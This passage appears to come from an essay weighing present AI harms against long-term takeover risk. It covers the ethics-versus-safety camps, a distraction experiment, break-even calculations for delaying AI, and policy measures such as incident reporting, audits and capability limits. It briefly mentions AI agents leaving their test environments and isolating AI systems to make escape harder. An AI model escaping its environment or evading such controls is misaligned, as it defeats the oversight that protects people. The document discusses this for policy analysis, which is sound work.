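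The Cambridge article recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead to catch problems while they are visible but can still be changed. People struggle to predict what a technology will do before it is well developed, and once they can see its effects, it is often too late to change them. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The window for catching problems in time would be narrower if AI progress sped up sharply.

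### AI ethics, AI safety and a third camp

Many writers now call the two camps "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, thinks the fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics concentrates on harms from present technology, such as bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and carbon emissions, while AI safety deals with what happens once AI is capable enough to compete with people for control. People in both fields want AI to benefit society, and research on language models increasingly belongs to both.

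The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" can mislead. As Bristow and colleagues point out, biased police software is a safety matter for the people it affects, and whether to protect future generations is an ethical question. The names also obscure people who fit neither group. AlgorithmWatch, for example, works mainly on present harms. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how much attention superintelligence receives.

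Häggström adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who think that excessive caution is the greatest danger because it would delay AI's benefits. People have grouped the three camps in every possible way:

- In a 2023 public debate on whether AI poses an existential risk, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark.
- The AI ethicist Émile Torres puts safety researchers with accelerationists, because both communities have roots in the same futurist movements.
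- Häggström puts ethics with safety, because both want companies to proceed with caution.

Which people belong in the same camp depends on the question. Mitchell and LeCun agreed that the existential risk was not real, but they might still disagree about how strictly to regulate hiring software. A person's view of an AI takeover is therefore a poor guide to their views on other AI issues.

### The differences that remain

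Some disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the labels "safety" and "ethics". Bristow and colleagues think one of the deepest is factual. People on the safety side generally expect that, if AI keeps improving, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. People on the ethics side tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Better evidence, including from incidents like those of 2026, could narrow that disagreement.

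Another disagreement is about values. AI ethics researchers usually give special weight to people who are already disadvantaged, while AI safety researchers usually try to protect as many people as possible, including future ones. A biased hiring system harms particular groups and may benefit others, so unfairness is central to the problem. An AI takeover that killed everyone would be a catastrophe even if the harm were spread equally. Someone could care about both fairness and the number of people protected, but more evidence about AI won't settle how to weigh them against each other.

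Permanence matters most to the argument about sustainability. Societies usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes. That can work for hiring software, because people can compensate some victims, change the rules and try again. It partly works for electricity, since a country can close a gas plant but can't easily remove the carbon dioxide the plant has emitted. If an AI takeover were permanent, people would have to prevent it without having seen one. They could still learn from smaller failures, but only if those failures came first and resembled a takeover.

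## Weighing present harms, long-term risk and the cost of delay

Some critics think warnings about runaway AI do harm because they draw attention away from people AI is already hurting and help the companies that build it. This criticism became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk.

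Three days later, DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of the AI industry, published a reply from the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models that the letter had cited. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

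The journal *Nature* repeated the charge in a June 2023 editorial, which Price (2024) quotes and attacks in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* makes an environmental version of the argument. It argues that a focus on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people and the planet, and gives an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

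### Who benefits from the warnings

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions the sincerity of industry leaders who warn about extinction. It argues that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The challenge is fair, although a leader might keep going because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build such systems first. It also bears more on the leaders' sincerity than on whether AI is dangerous, since a company can profit from a true warning.

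Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that the warnings have the effects critics describe. They think the success of ChatGPT explains the almost eightfold rise in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion, better than talk of extinction does. They also doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, the company took it offline because such failures damage its brand immediately. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

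They conclude that the charge is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. Their examples also can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, but this example is much weaker now because the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies after the 2024 election.

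Present harms may lose more attention to AI's benefits than to long-term risk. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. The committees consistently emphasised benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely.

### Testing for distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite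 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

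| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. After statistical adjustment, the only clearly significant result in the table is the rise of 0.18, the opposite of what distraction would produce. People in the third experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

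This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read only five headlines. Participants could also rate one concern higher without rating another lower, whereas a government can't spend the same money on two problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

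*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle who sets institutions' agendas, where funding and expertise go, or what regulators focus on. A proper test would track budgets, laws and research agendas over several years and compare places where concern about extinction rose by different amounts.

Such a test would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from the influence of the AI industry. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers overlook addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, and suggests several influences on what they study. One is that AI companies have the money and computing power and hire much of the talent, so academic research has shifted towards their interests. If so, some present harms would get little attention even if nobody worried about an AI takeover.

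People who fear extinction may even have a reason to talk about it less. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a professional interest in which messages work. But if they are right, people working to prevent extinction and people working on present harms need each other more than they tend to admit.

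### Managing both risks

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, point out that companies routinely manage very different kinds of danger. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also plan for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable, and its board would not call either task a distraction from the other. Sætra and Danaher suggest charting AI risks by likelihood and impact. On their tentative chart, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower overall impact.

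An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Charting the risks would at least make people say which estimate they disagree about. People would still have to decide how much to spend on each risk, though, and a chart can make a permanent loss look like just a larger recoverable one. Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics regard risk assessment as political, because choosing which risks to chart already favours certain people. They also accept that if public attention really is scarce, critics have a serious argument for giving less of it to extinction.

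Price replies to critics that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI researchers who warn of catastrophe to the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather in 1986. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA launched, and all seven crew members died. Price suggests the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Carlsmith's original estimate for AI, about 5%, is half a million times higher.

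This is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, but we can't use it to decide how long to wait. Keeping a shuttle on the ground endangers nobody, but if safe AI could help prevent pandemics and wars, delaying it would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Owe and Baum describe this dilemma but don't put numbers on it. Suppose that AI built now would have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a delay would cut this to 5%. Suppose also that other hazards, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, have a probability *h* of causing one each year until safe AI arrives and removes them. If people go ahead now, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%. If they wait *D* years, it is 0.95 × (1 − *h*)<sup>*D*</sup>. The longest delay worth having is the one that makes the two equal:

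0.95 × (1 − *h*)<sup>*D*</sup> = 0.90

| Yearly risk from other hazards | Longest delay worth having |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 540 years |
| 0.1% | about 54 years |
| 1% | about 5 years |

The *Stern Review* used the 0.1% annual rate, which Ng thought too high. An annual rate of 1% would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Someone who counts all future lives therefore has good reason to accept a long delay, as long as it makes AI safer.

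The delays in the table are break-even points, which are longer than the best delays. Waiting another year makes sense only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds from other hazards. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, so that the risk falls from 10% to 9%, then to 8.1%, and so on. If other hazards add 0.1% a year, the best delay is 22 years, by which time the risk from AI is about 1%. If they add 1% a year, the best delay is one year.

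The delay might also fail. If it had only a 50% chance of halving the risk from AI and otherwise had no effect, the break-even point at 0.1% a year would fall from 54 years to 27. If careful developers waited while a reckless one went ahead, the risk from AI could rise to 15%, and at that level no delay would be worthwhile.

On the other hand, people can make waiting less dangerous by reducing the other threats directly, as Owe and Baum recommend. If better vaccines and arms control halved the other hazards from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, the break-even delay would double to about 108 years. It would also double if advanced AI could remove only half of the other hazards, because waiting would then mean giving up less protection. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to remove most of the other hazards and expect other measures to do little.

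### Counting only people alive now

The longest delay worth having can be much shorter for someone who cares only about people who already exist. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If safe AI would cure ageing and most diseases, each year of delay would deprive those people of the chance of a much longer life. Adding this 0.75% to the 0.1% from other hazards gives a yearly loss of 0.85%, which cuts the longest worthwhile delay from 54 years to about six.

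If AI would not lengthen lives, however, people alive now would lose much less by waiting. They might be poorer than they could have been, but a catastrophe after their deaths would not affect them.

The economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off between wealth and survival in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it before stopping. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the best choice is

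*T* = 1/δ − *v*/*g*

where δ is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is how much people value a year of life compared with what they consume in it. With *v* set at 6, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, but there would be a one in three chance that everyone died first.

Few people would accept that bet, and a small change to the model means it is no longer the best choice. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that even unlimited wealth could raise wellbeing only up to a limit, the best choice drops to about four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. People who are already fairly comfortable have little reason to risk their lives for more money.

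Longer lives are a much stronger reason to take the risk, and Jones considers this case too. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by another 1% a year. The rest of their lives is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halved the death rate, that value would rise to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. People would then break even at a 25% risk of extinction, even if AI made them no richer.

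Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only existing people and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If people have 40 years left on average, but could live for another 1,400 with superintelligence's help, then building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97%. In many versions of his model, though, developers do best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

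The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years, which nobody can verify in advance. If AI added only 10 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 20%. In 2013, by contrast, Bostrom counted all possible future lives, and a delay of several million years seemed brief to him. The case for treating runaway AI as a sustainability problem rests on that earlier way of counting, so people who accept that case should be much more willing to wait than people who count only themselves and their contemporaries.

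### Calls to slow down and the opposition to them

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would last six months. Assuming other hazards carry a risk of 0.1% a year, it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9.95%. For someone who counts only people alive now and expects AI to end ordinary death, the pause would have to cut the risk to about 9.6%. Both reductions seem small enough to achieve, but the calculation assumes that everyone pauses and uses the time well.

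In September 2026, Chan and colleagues asked governments to develop ways to pace and constrain automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate halt. They want these measures ready in advance because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking.

Some opponents of such limits worry about innovation. Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. Migineishvili and colleagues report that the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and threatened to withhold federal funds from states that restricted AI's expansion, but Congress rejected the proposal. The number of state laws on AI had grown from one in 2016 to more than 131 in 2024.

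Other opponents worry about power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. DAIR instead objected to the 2023 letter's priorities and to leaving the decisions to technology leaders and industry-funded academics. Its researchers did not want the AI race to continue, and they described it as a set of decisions driven by profit rather than "a preordained path". Someone who wants to slow AI down could accept most of DAIR's argument.

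### Measures that help with both

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who led the 2026 proposals, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. The clearest examples are measures that let outsiders see what companies are doing.

Incident reporting can help with both present harms and long-term risk. A regulator that receives reports of wrongly rejected job applicants and of agents leaving their test environments can spot patterns that no single company would notice. Chan and colleagues want companies to report incidents involving systems used only internally, since the public might otherwise never hear of such incidents. Countries could also share incident reports, to reduce the chance that one mistakes another's accident for an attack.

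Outside audits help in a similar way. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent auditors or government bodies could test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently. They cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, as a model. Auditors with that access could also check claims about bias or energy use.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that debate should centre on accountability rather than on superhuman AI. DAIR's researchers likewise want companies to answer for what their products do. Reporting and audits provide much of this accountability, and both groups can support them without believing in an AI takeover.

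The same measures could settle some of the disputes about self-improvement. Estimates of the returns to research effort are poor partly because outsiders don't know how companies divide research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want companies to report this, along with the share of research that AI produces and how quickly software becomes more efficient.

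Several governments already require some reporting. Chan and colleagues cite frameworks including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act, all from 2025. They find that existing rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Some companies publish such figures voluntarily, but unevenly.

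### Measures that force a choice

Other proposals help mainly with one kind of harm, or help with one at the expense of the other.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing biased material from training data | Can make decisions fairer | Probably small |
| Publishing how models work | Lets outsiders find faults and hold companies to account | Could help reckless developers to catch up |
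| Rules only for the most capable systems | Miss most hiring and welfare software | Cover the systems that matter most |
| Limits on how fast capability may rise | Little effect on systems already in use | More time to find and fix problems |
| Testing AI researchers on isolated networks | Little effect outside the laboratory | Makes escape harder |

Swoboda and colleagues give the first row as an example of a real trade-off. In the second, DAIR's demand that companies disclose their training data and model designs conflicts with the wish to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Confidential reports to a regulator would partly resolve this conflict, but the public would then have to trust the regulator. Newsom gave the third as one of the reasons for his veto, arguing that a focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could do as much damage.

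The cost of delay matters most in the fourth row. Limits on capability might include a cap on how much it may rise in a given period, or a power to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Such limits could postpone new medicines, and patients could die waiting for them. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest using tax incentives, computing power and prizes to steer AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. They want governments to develop ways to verify that others are complying with an agreement to slow down, because competitors would otherwise have a strong reason to cheat.

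Even measures that help with both kinds of harm need staff. Suppose a regulator can afford one more team of inspectors. If the team checked hiring software like the system in the earlier example, it might prevent about 3,000 unfair rejections a year. If it worked inside an AI company and cut the chance of human extinction by one in 10 million, it would save 800 lives in expectation among people alive now, and far more if future people count. Anyone can check the first figure by testing the software again, but nobody can measure the second. A legislature could keep the two kinds of work from competing directly by giving each its own budget, as many countries do for food safety and nuclear safety, though the money would still come from the same taxpayers.
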